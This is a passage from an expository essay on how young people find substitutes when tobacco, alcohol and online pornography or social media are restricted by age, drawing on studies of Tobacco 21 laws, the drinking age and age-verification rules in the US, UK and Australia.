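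The shift to social sources also varies with age. In Oregon, 11th-graders in places with better compliance relied more on social sources and less on shops, while 8th-graders, who are about 13, did the opposite. The committee suggests that 11th-graders had friends old enough to buy for them, whereas 8th-graders' friends were all underage, so stricter shops cut off the friends' supply too and left the 8th-graders trying to buy for themselves. The committee concluded that social sources replace shops least for the youngest smokers, and advocates of a higher age limit used the same reasoning.

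### Moving the age to 21

When the minimum age is 18, a 16-year-old can usually find a legal buyer easily, because some schoolmates, friends of friends, coworkers and older siblings are 18. If the age rises to 21, the youngest legal buyers have mostly left school. In an unpublished survey of 539 high-school students, 90% of the adults who bought tobacco for minors were under 21. Raising the limit therefore restricts the people who supply minors, as well as stopping 18- to 20-year-olds from legally buying tobacco for themselves.

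In 2005, Needham, Massachusetts, became the first town to raise the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. A survey later found lower smoking rates there than in neighbouring towns, according to Abouk, De and Pesko's *Estimating the Effects of Tobacco-21 on Youth Tobacco Use and Sales* (2024). This is weak evidence, because Needham may have differed from its neighbours in other ways. Statewide Tobacco 21 laws began with Hawaii and California in 2016 and made larger comparisons possible.

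*Do State Tobacco 21 Laws Work?* (Bryan, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) compared changes in smoking in 17 states that raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 with changes over the same years in states that had not. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any trend that the two groups of states share. The laws reduced the share of 18-to-20-year-olds who had smoked in the past month by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points, a drop of between a fifth and a third. Smoking did not change significantly among people in their twenties whom the laws did not cover, which makes it less likely that something else was reducing smoking in those states. But most of the laws were new, and only seven of the 17 states had data from a year or more after the change.

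The results by age suggest that the effect depended on who a smoker knew socially. The first three rows of the table come from a telephone survey of adults and the last two from a survey of high-school students, so the two sets are not strictly comparable.

| Age | Change in past-month cigarette smoking |
|---|---|
| 18 | down 6.0 to 7.6 points |
| 19–20 | down 1.5 to 2.7 points |
| 21–23 | no significant change |
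| 16–17 (students) | down 2.8 points |
| 13–15 (students) | little evidence of change |

Like 18-year-olds, people aged 19 and 20 lost the right to buy tobacco, but they are more likely to know someone through college or work who is old enough to buy it. Bryan and colleagues think this is why smoking fell much less among them than among 18-year-olds. If so, the restriction had several times the effect on people who lacked another easy source. The researchers also suggest that a minimum age of 19 might have achieved much of the benefit, because it too would have removed legal buyers from most schools.

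The fall in smoking at 16 and 17 is an example of diffusion of benefits, since the law already barred that age group from buying cigarettes. More than three-quarters of smokers aged 16 and 17 get cigarettes through other people, many of whom are 18. Bryan and colleagues can't separate the loss of these suppliers from two other possible causes. A 16-year-old with a fake ID finds it harder to pass for 21 than for 18, and younger students may copy 18-year-olds who have stopped smoking.

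Imitation can multiply the law's effect. If each person who quits smoking leads m others to quit on average, and they have the same influence in turn, the total effect is 1/(1 − m) times the original one. With m at 0.2, every four people who quit because of the law lead to one more who quits because of them. Supply among smokers has a similar multiplier, since one regular buyer may keep several friends in cigarettes. This can work against the law, because one remaining buyer can undo much of what it achieved.

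Other studies cast some doubt on the benefit to younger teenagers. Cotti, DeCicca and Nesson (2024), in *The Effects of Tobacco 21 Laws on Smoking and Vaping*, followed the same individuals over several years and found no fall in smoking among 12-to-17-year-olds. Abouk and colleagues, using a different school survey, found a drop of 0.7 points among 8th-graders by one method. They present their results for younger students with caution because trends in the two groups of areas had not been parallel beforehand. Even Bryan and colleagues found no evidence that 16- and 17-year-olds vaped less, although losing their older suppliers should have affected their access to e-cigarettes too.

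The evidence is firmer for students in their last year of school. Abouk and colleagues estimate that Tobacco 21 laws reduced past-month smoking among 12th-graders by 2.1 percentage points, about 20%, and vaping by 7.7 points, more than half. The fall in smoking came mainly from students who would have smoked "once or twice", and they found no effect on regular smoking. DiFranza found nearly the reverse for enforcement in shops, which reduced daily smoking but had no effect on first experiments. The two findings are compatible if each policy affects the people who depend on the source it closes, since daily smokers buy from shops and beginners depend on older friends.

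Stopping only casual users can leave most of the harm in place, but smoking is different because experimenters become addicts. Nearly 80% of adult daily smokers began smoking daily before 21, but only 46% did so before 18, according to figures in Bryan and colleagues. A law that stops people from experimenting in those years can prevent harm much later.

Tobacco 21 laws would not prevent much if people simply started at 21 instead, which would be displacement in time. Cotti and colleagues could check for this because some people in their data had been under a Tobacco 21 law and then aged out of it. They found that the effect lasted past 21 for at least some people. Among those who neither smoked nor vaped when the study began, people who had once been under such a law were 3.2 to 3.4 percentage points less likely to smoke or vape at ages 21 to 25 than people who never had been.

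### Where the young adults went instead

Cotti and colleagues also asked how smokers aged 18 to 20 got their cigarettes. Before the laws, 89% usually bought their own, and 86% usually did so in their home state. The laws reduced the first share by about 33 percentage points and the second by about 44. Subtracting these estimates suggests that, among those who still smoked, roughly 56% usually bought their own and 42% usually did so in their home state.

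| Usual way of getting cigarettes, smokers aged 18–20 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Buys their own in the home state | 86% | about 42% |
| Buys their own in another state | 3% | about 14% |
| Does not buy their own | 11% | about 44% |

The largest shift was to getting cigarettes from other people, and a smaller one was to buying them in other states. About two in five of the remaining smokers still usually bought their own cigarettes in their home state, where the law forbade shops to sell to them. Many shops were evidently not complying, but some were. Abouk and colleagues found that shops became nearly 19 percentage points more likely to refuse a sale to 12th-graders who had been old enough to buy cigarettes before the change.

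People who live near a border can avoid a local law by buying on the other side. Abouk and colleagues found larger effects from state laws than from city or county ones, as would be expected if some buyers drove to the next town. Friedman and Wu, whom they cite, estimated that local laws in metropolitan areas still cut smoking at ages 18 to 20 by 3.1 percentage points.

For e-cigarettes, Bryan and colleagues compared surveys of 18-year-old students from 2017 and 2019. Vaping rose from 17.6% to 23.6% in states that raised the age limit between the surveys and from 20.6% to 30.8% in states without such a law, so it rose 4.2 points less under the new laws. The share of students who usually bought e-cigarettes themselves fell by 6.3 points relative to the other states, and the share who usually borrowed them or got them from an adult rose by 2.5 points. That increase replaced about 40% of the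 lost purchases. Because they had only two surveys to compare, Bryan and colleagues treat this result as descriptive, and a few states with unusual trends could change it substantially.

### Whether the surveys can be believed

All these estimates of smoking rely on what young people say about themselves. A law against selling them cigarettes may make them less willing to admit that they smoke, and the resulting drop in reports would look the same as a real fall in smoking.

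Cotti and colleagues used urine samples to study how Tobacco 21 laws affected nicotine use and smoking among 18-to-20-year-olds. The body turns nicotine into cotinine, which indicates recent use of any nicotine product, including e-cigarettes. Another compound, NNAL, comes from a chemical found in tobacco but barely present in e-cigarette vapour. After the laws took effect, cotinine fell in this age group in the team's main estimates. If fewer of them were smoking, NNAL should have fallen too, but the evidence that it did was weak and inconsistent.

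The team then looked only at people whose NNAL was high enough to make them almost certain smokers. After a law took effect, those under 21 became 70 to 74 percentage points less likely to describe themselves as smokers. An effect that large is hard to believe, and the team emphasises that the sample was very small. But if even a fraction of the effect is real, other studies have exaggerated the benefits of the laws. Young smokers might also answer less truthfully about where they got their cigarettes.

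Sales records avoid this problem. Abouk and colleagues used data from about 26,000 shops and found that cigarette sales fell by 7.1% after the laws. In the counties with the largest share of people under 21, they fell by 12.4%, and e-cigarette sales fell by 69.3%. This is good evidence that young people bought less in these shops, but weaker evidence that they smoked less, because purchases that moved online or across a county line also disappear from the records. The data also covered only about 2% of purchases at convenience stores and left out vape shops. An earlier study of California and Hawaii found that cigarette sales fell by 13% to 18%, but it counted sales to people of all ages. A law aimed at such a small group of smokers would have to be remarkably effective to account for a fall that large.

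Together, the cotinine results, the sales data and the pattern by age make it unlikely that the decline was entirely due to more people hiding their smoking. How much of the decline was real is uncertain, and the lower estimates deserve more weight. In Cotti and colleagues' own survey data, which follow individuals and so control for more of the differences between them, smoking at ages 18 to 20 fell by 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points, or 10% to 14%.

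### Switching to another product

Young people who cannot get one nicotine product may also try another. Before Tobacco 21, many states set a minimum age for e-cigarettes alone. Abouk and colleagues list five studies that found these laws increased cigarette smoking among young people and one that found the opposite.

This displacement could be malign. In a survey they cite, experts estimated on average that e-cigarettes carry about a third of the risk of cigarettes. For a teenager who switches from vaping to smoking, r would then be about 3, and an age limit on e-cigarettes would do more harm than good if more than a third of the people it blocked made that switch. A restriction on the safer of two products can therefore do net harm even when most of the people it blocks don't switch to the other. The five studies don't establish that more than a third switched.

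Tobacco 21 laws cover both cigarettes and e-cigarettes, so young people can't simply switch to whichever one they can still buy legally. But the laws seem to have made 12th-graders more afraid of e-cigarettes without consistently changing how they saw cigarettes, and Abouk and colleagues worry that this could keep some smokers from switching to e-cigarettes as the less harmful product. There is little sign that young people turned to other drugs instead. Bryan and colleagues found that marijuana use among 18-year-old students fell by 3 to 5 percentage points after the laws, perhaps because some of them had used the same devices to vape nicotine and marijuana.

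Congress raised the age to 21 nationwide in December 2019, a few months before the pandemic changed how young people met, shopped and smoked, which makes the federal law much harder to evaluate than the state laws. Early enforcement was poor. According to *A Rapid Evaluation of the US Federal Tobacco 21 (T21) Law*, only 17.0% of the middle- and high-school students who tried to buy cigarettes in 2020 said that a clerk had refused them because of their age. Researchers have not settled which racial groups benefited more from a higher age limit. The same evaluation found that state laws had protected white young adults from smoking but not those from minority groups, and suggested weaker age checks in minority neighbourhoods as a reason. Bryan and colleagues had found larger effects among African Americans, and suggested that shops checked African American customers' identity cards more often.

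### How much moved and how much disappeared

The studies don't report a switching share, but Cotti and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for 18-to-20-year-olds. Of every 100 smokers before a law, 86 usually buy their own cigarettes in their home state. If smoking then falls by 14%, 86 smokers remain, and about 42% of them, or 36 people, still buy at home. So 50 people have stopped buying at home. Fourteen of them have stopped smoking and the other 36 have found another source, a switching share of 72%.

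The law blocked 50 of the 86 home buyers, so b in the formula b(1 − s·r) is 0.58. A cigarette from a friend is as harmful as one from a shop, and Abouk and colleagues found no significant change in how much 12th-grade smokers smoked, so r is probably close to 1. Taking r as 1, the formula gives a fall of 0.58 × 0.28, or 16%, among those who had bought at home.

The estimated switching share depends heavily on how far smoking fell. With Bryan and colleagues' largest estimate, a 34% fall, the same calculation gives about 42%, close to the 40% for e-cigarettes. If smokers became less willing to admit to smoking, the true share is higher than either calculation gives. It is also higher if some of those who quit had never bought their own, because more of the home buyers must then have switched. A reasonable range for cigarettes is therefore about two-fifths to four-fifths, with the upper half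 more likely. Most of those who switched relied on other people, and a smaller number shopped in another state.

Researchers have no comparable figures for minors. Estimates of how much enforcement in shops reduced youth smoking range from zero, in the Massachusetts trial, to 70%, in one of the controlled studies that DiFranza and colleagues cite. That range is too wide to show how much was displaced. When the minimum age was 18, legal buyers were in the same classrooms as minors. Raising it to 21 made some of those suppliers harder to find. The change had the least effect on people who already smoked regularly and on 19- and 20-year-olds who knew someone who was 21.

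## The legal drinking age and its substitutes

Smoking usually kills people decades after they start, so the tobacco studies had to measure smoking and assume that harm would follow. Alcohol can kill a teenager the night he drinks it, and the authorities record these deaths, so researchers don't have to rely on what teenagers report in surveys. They can therefore measure how much harm remains after people have found ways around the drinking age.

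American states also lowered the drinking age and later raised it. When Prohibition ended in 1933, 32 states set the minimum age for buying alcohol at 21. Between 1970 and 1975, 29 states lowered theirs, as Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar recount in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (1996). Crashes among teenagers rose, and some states began to reverse the change. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from any state that kept a lower age, and by 1988 every state had moved to 21. Because states changed their laws at different times, researchers could compare those that had made the change with those that had not.

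Wagenaar and Toomey (2002), in *Effects of Minimum Drinking Age Laws*, reviewed the studies published from 1960 to 1999. Of 33 higher-quality analyses of drinking, 11 found significantly less drinking with a higher minimum age, one found more, and 21 found no significant effect. The pattern was clearer for crashes, where 46 of 79 higher-quality analyses found significantly fewer with a higher age and none found more.

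A count like this doesn't show how large the effects were. Public Health Law Research's *Setting minimum legal drinking age 21 years* cites a 2001 review by Shults and colleagues, which found a median 17% fall in alcohol-related crashes after states raised the age to 21 and a median 8% rise after states lowered it.

Studies from other countries are fewer and less consistent. After three Australian states lowered their drinking ages, injuries and drink-driving offences rose among young men, but deaths did not change significantly. When Ontario raised its age, researchers found no significant change in students' drinking, drink-driving convictions or driver deaths.

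### Either side of a twenty-first birthday

Carpenter and Dobkin (2009), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, compared people just under 21 with people just over it. The two groups are nearly the same age and differ mainly in whether they can legally buy a drink. If deaths jump at the birthday, legal access is the likely cause. The method, regression discontinuity, fits one trend line to the ages below the cut-off and another to the ages above it. In its simplest form,

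deaths at age a = α + β(a − 21) + D·[τ + γ(a − 21)]

where D is 0 before the birthday and 1 after it. The slopes β and γ allow for the gradual changes that come with age, and τ is the jump.

| Outcome | Change at 21 |
|---|---|
| Days on which people drink | up 21% |
| Deaths from all causes | up 9% |
| Deaths in motor-vehicle accidents | up 14% |
| Suicides | up 15% |
| Alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths | up 30% |

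According to Conversable Economist's *The Case Against Reducing the Drinking Age* (2011), deaths from internal causes hardly jump, as one would expect if alcohol causes the jump in other deaths.

The 20-year-olds in this comparison could already get alcohol through friends who were 21, shops that didn't check ages and, in some cases, false identity cards. The jump at 21 shows how much legal access added to these sources, so it measures the effect of the restriction after displacement. It may understate the effect on 18-year-olds, who are likely to know fewer people old enough to buy for them.

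However, people may drink heavily when they first get legal access, whatever their age, in which case a limit of 21 only postpones some of the deaths. Miron and Tetelbaum (2009) raise this objection in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* and add that other things may change at around 21, such as driving to work.

Carpenter and Dobkin (2011), in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health*, therefore used a second method, tracking deaths as states changed their laws in the 1970s and 1980s. Both methods suggest that lowering the age to 18 would cause about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 people aged 18 to 20. The paper was a reply to the Amethyst Initiative, a group of more than 100 college presidents and other officials who argued that the drinking age of 21 was making young people's drinking more dangerous.

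Later work finds that other harms also rise at the same birthday. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2017) reports increases of 8.4 hospital admissions and 71.3 emergency visits per 10,000 person-years. The result for suicide looks less secure. *Alcohol-Induced Deaths & the Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (DeSimone) found that the jump in suicides had shrunk substantially since the financial crisis and had always come from gun suicides.

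### The states that moved first

Miron and Tetelbaum first reproduced the usual result. Using data from 1976 to 2005, they estimated that a drinking age of 21 cut traffic deaths among 18-to-20-year-olds by about 8%. When they removed Illinois, Maryland, Michigan and New Jersey, the four earliest states to return to 21, the estimate fell to 3.5% and was no longer statistically significant. Among states that changed in 1985 or later, under federal pressure, it was below 1%.

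Miron and Tetelbaum suspect that the early states differed from the others. Those states may have raised the age because their residents were already angry about drunk driving, and may also have introduced other measures or enforced the law more strictly. Even in those states, deaths were 16.7% lower in the year of the change but only 5.4% lower one to two years later, and the second figure was not significant. They suggest that the higher age disrupted young people's "supply networks", which then recovered. If they are right, the switching share rose from a low level to nearly 1 within a couple of years.

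This criticism is partly right. States did not adopt the law at random times, and road deaths had been falling since 1969 as cars became safer, so simple before-and-after comparisons probably overstate the law's effect. The US road safety agency's estimate that the law had saved 21,887 lives by 2002 is somewhat suspect for the same reason.

The claim that the law did nothing is much weaker. The estimate without the four early states is imprecise, consistent with anything from a fall in deaths of about 10% to a rise of about 4%. In the states that changed last, deaths appeared to rise by about 10% one to two years after the change. Miron and Tetelbaum note that deaths in those states seem to have been rising beforehand, which suggests that something other than the drinking age was pushing them up.

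The birthday comparison doesn't depend on when or why any state acted. It also suggests that supply networks did not recover fully, since 20-year-olds with a fully adequate substitute would have no reason to drink more at 21. DeSimone found that the effect on deaths at 21 was generally large, and highly significant in the years since 2010, more than two decades after the last state changed its law.

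### Driving to drink

When states had different drinking ages, a 19-year-old could drive to the next state, drink legally in a bar and drive home. *The fatal toll of driving to drink* (Lovenheim and Slemrod, 2010) mapped fatal crashes from 1977 to 2002 to examine how this affected the benefits of a higher drinking age.

In counties within 25 miles of a place with a lower drinking age, a higher age did not reduce young people's involvement in fatal crashes, and it increased involvement among drivers aged 18 and 19. Farther from the border, the higher age reduced involvement, as other studies had found. Displacement was malign for teenagers near a border because those who got drunk on the other side had to drive home, which put the relative harm r above 1. Tobacco buyers who crossed a border, by contrast, only made the law they were avoiding less effective.

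Lovenheim and Slemrod estimate that between a quarter and a third of the total reduction in traffic deaths involving 18-year-olds came from states adopting the same drinking age, which meant teenagers could no longer drive to another state to drink legally. For 19-year-olds, the share was over 15%.

This offers another possible answer to Miron and Tetelbaum. When one of the last states raised its drinking age, some of the lives it saved would have been those of teenagers from neighbouring states, and a study that measures the benefit only inside that state will miss them.

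### Friends, parents and shops

Most under-age drinkers can get alcohol without crossing a border. In 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, adults over 21 were the most common source of alcohol for 18-to-20-year-olds, and most of the school students surveyed said it was easy to get. In Ontario, 66% of students in grades 7 to 13 said the same, and most often got alcohol at home or from older buyers. In a Massachusetts survey, 80% of students reported easy access. These figures come from Wagenaar and Toomey's review.

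Young drinkers get alcohol from different sources as they get older. In one Maryland county, under-age high-school students mostly got it from older people, while under-age college students mostly bought their own. A Canadian study, *Sources of alcohol and associations with drinking frequency and binge drinking* (2026), found that parents were the most common main source, particularly for teenagers who drank only occasionally. Shops mattered more to those who were older or drank more often.

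The Canadian teenagers who relied on friends, parties or shops were more likely to binge frequently than those who relied on their parents. That could mean that parents are a less harmful substitute, with a lower r, or that heavy drinkers avoid asking their parents for alcohol. *Does the social context of early alcohol use affect risky drinking*, an Australian study that followed 1,943 adolescents, gives little support to the idea that family drinking is safe. Participants who had repeatedly drunk with their family in early adolescence were 1.9 times as likely to drink at risky levels later.

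Shops also often sold alcohol to under-age buyers. In American tests from the 1990s, buyers who were under age or looked it typically succeeded about half the time, though one study of New York counties and Washington, D.C., found rates as high as 97% in places. In one Swiss canton, 81% of under-age boys were served, and only 17% of owners and managers knew the correct minimum age.

Enforcement can lower these figures a lot. In Denver, it cut the success rate of under-age buyers from 59% to 28%. But if shops refuse independently of one another, a buyer who tries three would still succeed 63% of the time. *Overview of Preventive Interventions Addressing Underage Drinking* (2009) rates the evidence for identification checks as only mixed or emerging, because the studies either did not measure drinking or covered too few communities. William DeJong, a public health researcher at Boston University,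 is more confident. He cites trials in which student drinking fell after college towns enforced the law more strictly and told students they were doing so (Boston University School of Public Health, *New Report on Minimum Drinking Age Makes Strong Case for Existing Laws*, 2014).

Other laws target the people who supply minors. Under some states' social host laws, an injured third party can sue an adult who gave alcohol to a young person who then caused an injury or death. Some communities also require shops to register beer kegs, so that police who find one at an under-age party can trace the buyer. *Strategies to Prevent Underage Drinking* (2002) found little research on whether either measure works. Under both, the adult faces a penalty only if something goes wrong or the police turn up, so a 21-year-old who buys a few beers for a younger friend runs very little risk.

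### False identification

Estimates of how many young people use false identification vary enormously with the group surveyed.

| Group | Share who had used false or unauthorised identification |
|---|---|
| Students in grades 7–13, Ontario (1987) | 4.6% |
| Under-age college students, one Maryland county (1988) | 8% |
| Under-age high-school students, the same county (1988) | 10% |
| Undergraduates in health classes, one North Carolina university (1988) | 21% |
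| Undergraduates in sociology classes, one university (1996) | 46% |

The Ontario survey used a representative sample of students, while the 46% figure comes from students in certain courses at a single university. None of these figures is a good guide to the present.

The first and last of these studies both found that students who drank more were more likely to use a fake ID. Getting and using one takes money and some nerve, so fake IDs mostly appeal to people who want alcohol often. Their owners can also supply other students, since a shop that accepts the ID will sell enough for a whole party. The number of students with fake IDs therefore understates how much drinking the IDs make possible.

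### Cannabis as a substitute

Young people who can't easily get alcohol may use another drug. DiNardo and Lemieux, in *Alcohol, marijuana, and American youth* (2001), found that cannabis use moved in the opposite direction to alcohol use when states changed their drinking ages. Crost and Guerrero (2012) found the same pattern at the twenty-first birthday, after which people reported drinking on more days and using cannabis on fewer. On this evidence, the drinking age diverts some young people from alcohol to cannabis.

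Wagenaar and Toomey list three earlier surveys, two of Massachusetts teenagers and one of high-school seniors nationwide, that found no significant shift to cannabis or other illegal drugs after states raised the drinking age. In the tobacco research, cannabis use even fell among 18-year-old students after the age for buying cigarettes went up.

All these studies rely on what people say about their own drug use. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use* (Keyes, Brady and Li, 2015) instead uses toxicology tests from 7,191 drivers aged 16 to 25 who died within an hour of a crash. Drivers who had reached 21 were 14% more likely to test positive for alcohol alone. They were 24% less likely to test positive for cannabis alone, but the uncertainty ranged from 47% less likely to 10% more likely. Keyes and colleagues conclude that legal access to alcohol has only a marginal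 effect on cannabis use. Their data can't rule out a larger effect, because only 5.9% of the drivers tested positive for cannabis alone.

Some switching to cannabis seems likely, though how much is uncertain. It has not cancelled the short-term benefit of the drinking age. Carpenter and Dobkin's 9% jump in deaths at age 21 covers every cause, so the comparison already includes any deaths that cannabis causes among 20-year-olds, but it leaves out slower harms such as dependence.

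### Drinking out of sight

Critics of the law also argue that it moves drinking out of bars, where staff can refuse a drunk customer, and into places with no supervision. Jeffrey Tucker of the Foundation for Economic Education wrote in *Newsweek* that women under 21 "must retreat to dorm rooms and frat houses to drink", and that they are more vulnerable to rape there. The R Street Institute, a think tank, quotes this as an argument that stretches credulity.

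There is little evidence for the reasonable concern that a higher drinking age moves drinking to uncontrolled places. Wagenaar and Toomey list five studies that found no significant change in where people drank after states raised the age. Most surveyed students at a single university or in a single state, although one followed high-school seniors nationwide. A comparison of students at two universities, one in Louisiana and one in North Carolina, did find more drinking in uncontrolled places in the state with the higher drinking age. But it covered only a single point in time, so local drinking habits could explain the difference.

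The law may have pushed little under-age drinking into private places because so much of it was already there. Teenagers too young to drink even under the lower age limits had always drunk at parties and in cars. The death figures again limit how much harm this shift could have caused, because they include people who died after drinking unsupervised. They do not include assaults and rapes, which were Tucker's subject.

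### How a widely broken law reduces harm

A restriction can reduce harm even if nobody stops drinking. When Massachusetts raised its drinking age from 18 to 20, researchers compared its teenagers with those in New York. The Massachusetts teenagers changed how they got alcohol, but the share who drank and the amount they drank did not change significantly relative to New York, so by the usual measures displacement was complete. Yet they reported less driving after drinking, and fatal single-vehicle crashes at night, a standard proxy for drink-driving deaths, also fell. Total fatal crashes did not change significantly, so the evidence of reduced harm is only suggestive.

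DeJong gives a plausible reason for such a result. Minors who don't want to be caught drinking take fewer risks, and driving drunk can attract the police. If so, the switching share was close to 1 but r was below 1, because the same amount of alcohol did less damage when the drinker had a reason not to drive.

Not every study found that younger teenagers benefited. Miron and Tetelbaum found that deaths among drivers aged 17 and under rose by nearly 10% where the drinking age was 21. They suggest that these teenagers, having lost their 18-year-old suppliers, drank more heavily when they got alcohol. In another Massachusetts study, 16- and 17-year-olds reported less drink-driving and fewer crashes after the drinking age went up, but their fatal crashes did not fall significantly.

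A third of the higher-quality analyses found that drinking itself also fell, and two studies suggest that young people drank less often rather than less at a time. Psychology students in New York drank less often after the change, but the quantity they drank did not fall significantly. The national study of high-school seniors found less drinking but no significant change in how drunk they got or how long they stayed drunk. This fits how social supply works, since a 19-year-old who depends on an older friend can drink only when the friend is willing to buy, but can drink as much as anyone else once he has the alcohol.

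The price of alcohol deters young drinkers, as does the effort of getting it. Chaloupka, Grossman and Saffer (2002) report in *The Effects of Price on Alcohol Consumption and Alcohol-Related Problems* that young people's traffic deaths respond to the price of alcohol as well as to the drinking age. Evidently, a modest obstacle is enough to put many young drinkers off on some nights.

Some also obey the law because it is the law. *Environmental Influences on Young Adult Drinking* notes that the age limit of 21 reduced teenage drinking with little enforcement, and suggests that the limit established a norm against teenagers drinking. Wagenaar and Toomey's review also includes several studies that found few arrests or penalties for breaking the law. Fear of punishment can't explain much of the effect if punishment was this rare.

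The birthday figures allow a rough estimate of displacement. Suppose the law blocks every legal purchase by people just under 21, so that b is 1. Their drinking days are then 1/1.21, or 83%, of what they would be with legal access, so other sources replace about five-sixths of the drinking. For alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths, the same calculation gives 1/1.30, or 77%. If some of the jump at 21 is temporary celebration, both percentages are too low. A restriction can therefore leave most of an activity in place and still prevent many deaths if the activity is common and dangerous enough.

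The benefit may also last beyond 21. People who had been high-school seniors in states with a drinking age of 18 drank more in their early twenties than those from states with an age of 21, whether or not they went to college. This suggests that the law does more than postpone heavy drinking. Evidence on later life is mixed. A 2026 study, which the temperance group Movendi International describes in *Consistent minimum legal alcohol consumption age laws reduce long term alcohol harm*, grouped states by the history of their drinking ages. States that had raised the age steadily had the lowest alcohol use in later life, but also the highest rate of deaths from alcohol-related injuries among people aged 30 and over. Neither result is strong evidence about the drinking age itself, because states differ in many other ways, such as road conditions and how far people live from a hospital.

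## Online bans and age checks, where a substitute is a search away

Online bans and age checks resemble restrictions on AI more closely than age limits in shops do. Someone turned away by a website can open another in seconds, often for free and without asking anybody, whereas an under-age drinker usually needs someone willing to buy for him. Computers also record much of what people do next, so researchers can sometimes see which substitutes they use.

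### Pornography sites in the United States

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of their content was pornographic. Another 24 states passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, checked ages in Louisiana and blocked everyone, including adults, in nearly all of the other 24. Its rival XVideos, which has a Czech owner, ignored the laws.

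In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in states that passed an age-verification law with an estimate of what they would have been without it. They built the estimate from data on states without a law, a method called synthetic control. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell 51% below the estimate, while searches for XVideos rose 48.1% above it. Searches for VPNs (virtual private networks), which can make a user appear to be in another state, rose 23.6%. The team had registered its hypotheses in advance, and the results held up across 3,200 variations of the analysis.

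These percentages don't show that XVideos picked up nearly all the searches Pornhub lost, because each is a share of that term's own expected volume and Google publishes only relative volumes. Google also locates people by their internet address, so it counts a Texan whose VPN runs through California as a Californian.

Search data also can't show what minors did, although the laws were meant for them, because Google doesn't break the figures down by age. If minors made up 10% of the people searching for Pornhub, searches would fall by 51% if every minor and 46% of adults stopped, but also if no minors and 57% of adults did.

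*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used better data on adults, from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users who had installed software that recorded the sites they visited even when they used a VPN. The paper compared people in states where Pornhub had shut down with people in states where it had not, to work out what happened to every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites.

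| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Already spent on sites that ignored the laws | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, mainly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws | 10 |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 |

Of every 100 hours of viewing, the laws restricted 50, and 40 of those continued by another route. In the formula b(1 − s·r), applied to viewing time, b is 0.5 and s, the share that switched, is 0.8. If an hour by another route counts the same as an hour before, r is 1 and viewing falls by 10%. Most of the shortfall came from sites that never complied, but compliance by XVideos would not have stopped people from using VPNs. The effects were stable over the two months studied, and the team found no sign of a move to obscure sites outside the top 25.

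The panel software missed private browsing, and the team inferred VPN use from time people spent on Pornhub after it blocked their state. The evidence on minors was also indirect. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers would be hard to deter. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than without, which suggests the opposite. Brown and colleagues consider the question open.

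### Britain's age checks

British data do cover children. Since 25 July 2025, the UK has required pornography sites that host users' videos to check ages by a method more reliable than asking visitors to tick a box. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services of various kinds in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the first half. The ten most popular pornography sites now all check ages, as do most of the top 100. Many of these sites lost a lot of traffic, while some sites without checks gained visitors.

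Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) tracked 701 children aged 8 to 14 on their phones, tablets and computers between October 2025 and March 2026. In a four-week period, 54 of them visited a pornography site. About half of the 54 visited only sites with age checks. Nearly two-thirds of all visits lasted less than ten seconds.

Ofcom sees the short visits as evidence that checks deter children, but visits would also be short if children were hurrying from site to site looking for one they could get into. One 14-year-old boy began an evening by searching for a "video for age verification", apparently to fool a check that estimates age from a face. He then went through 21 pornography sites and found at least two without checks.

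Of the 257 sites the children visited, 47% were open to anyone. A child who picked two at random would have had about a 72% chance of finding an open one. But only about half of the children who visited these sites reached an open one, although 62% tried more than one site. A likely reason is that children start with famous sites, which all have checks. If so, the checks stop children who know only the famous sites but are much less effective against those who keep searching.

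One child accounted for more than half of all the time the children spent on these sites, so Ofcom left that child out of its averages. This makes the averages a better description of a typical visitor. But an estimate of how much viewing the checks prevent would have to include that child, for the same reason that the share of harm done by people who switch to a substitute matters more than the number of people who switch.

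The study can't show how much viewing fell after the checks came in, because Ofcom changed its methods after an earlier round of tracking and advises against comparing the two sets of results. Five children visited pornography sites in both rounds, and four of them visited more sites in the second. One boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub in the first round and visited no other pornography site. In the second, he spent an hour on 25 sites, nearly half of that time on one without age checks. But he was older by then, and five children are too few to support a general conclusion.

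The study could also miss children who used a VPN to evade the checks, because turning on a personal VPN on an iPhone or iPad switched off Ofcom's tracking software. In a separate Ofcom survey, 5% of children admitted bypassing an age check, and 25% of those aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. Many of those VPN users may have used it for something other than evading age checks.

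Closing the remaining sites would be slow. Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit about 20,000 pornography services. By July 2026 it had opened investigations into the providers of 88 such services, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026).

### Australia's ban for under-16s

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, judged that the law covered ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Companies can face penalties, but children and their parents can't.

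Companies reported removing access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, and to more than 310,000 others by March. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put its total for the first year at 1,536,000, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

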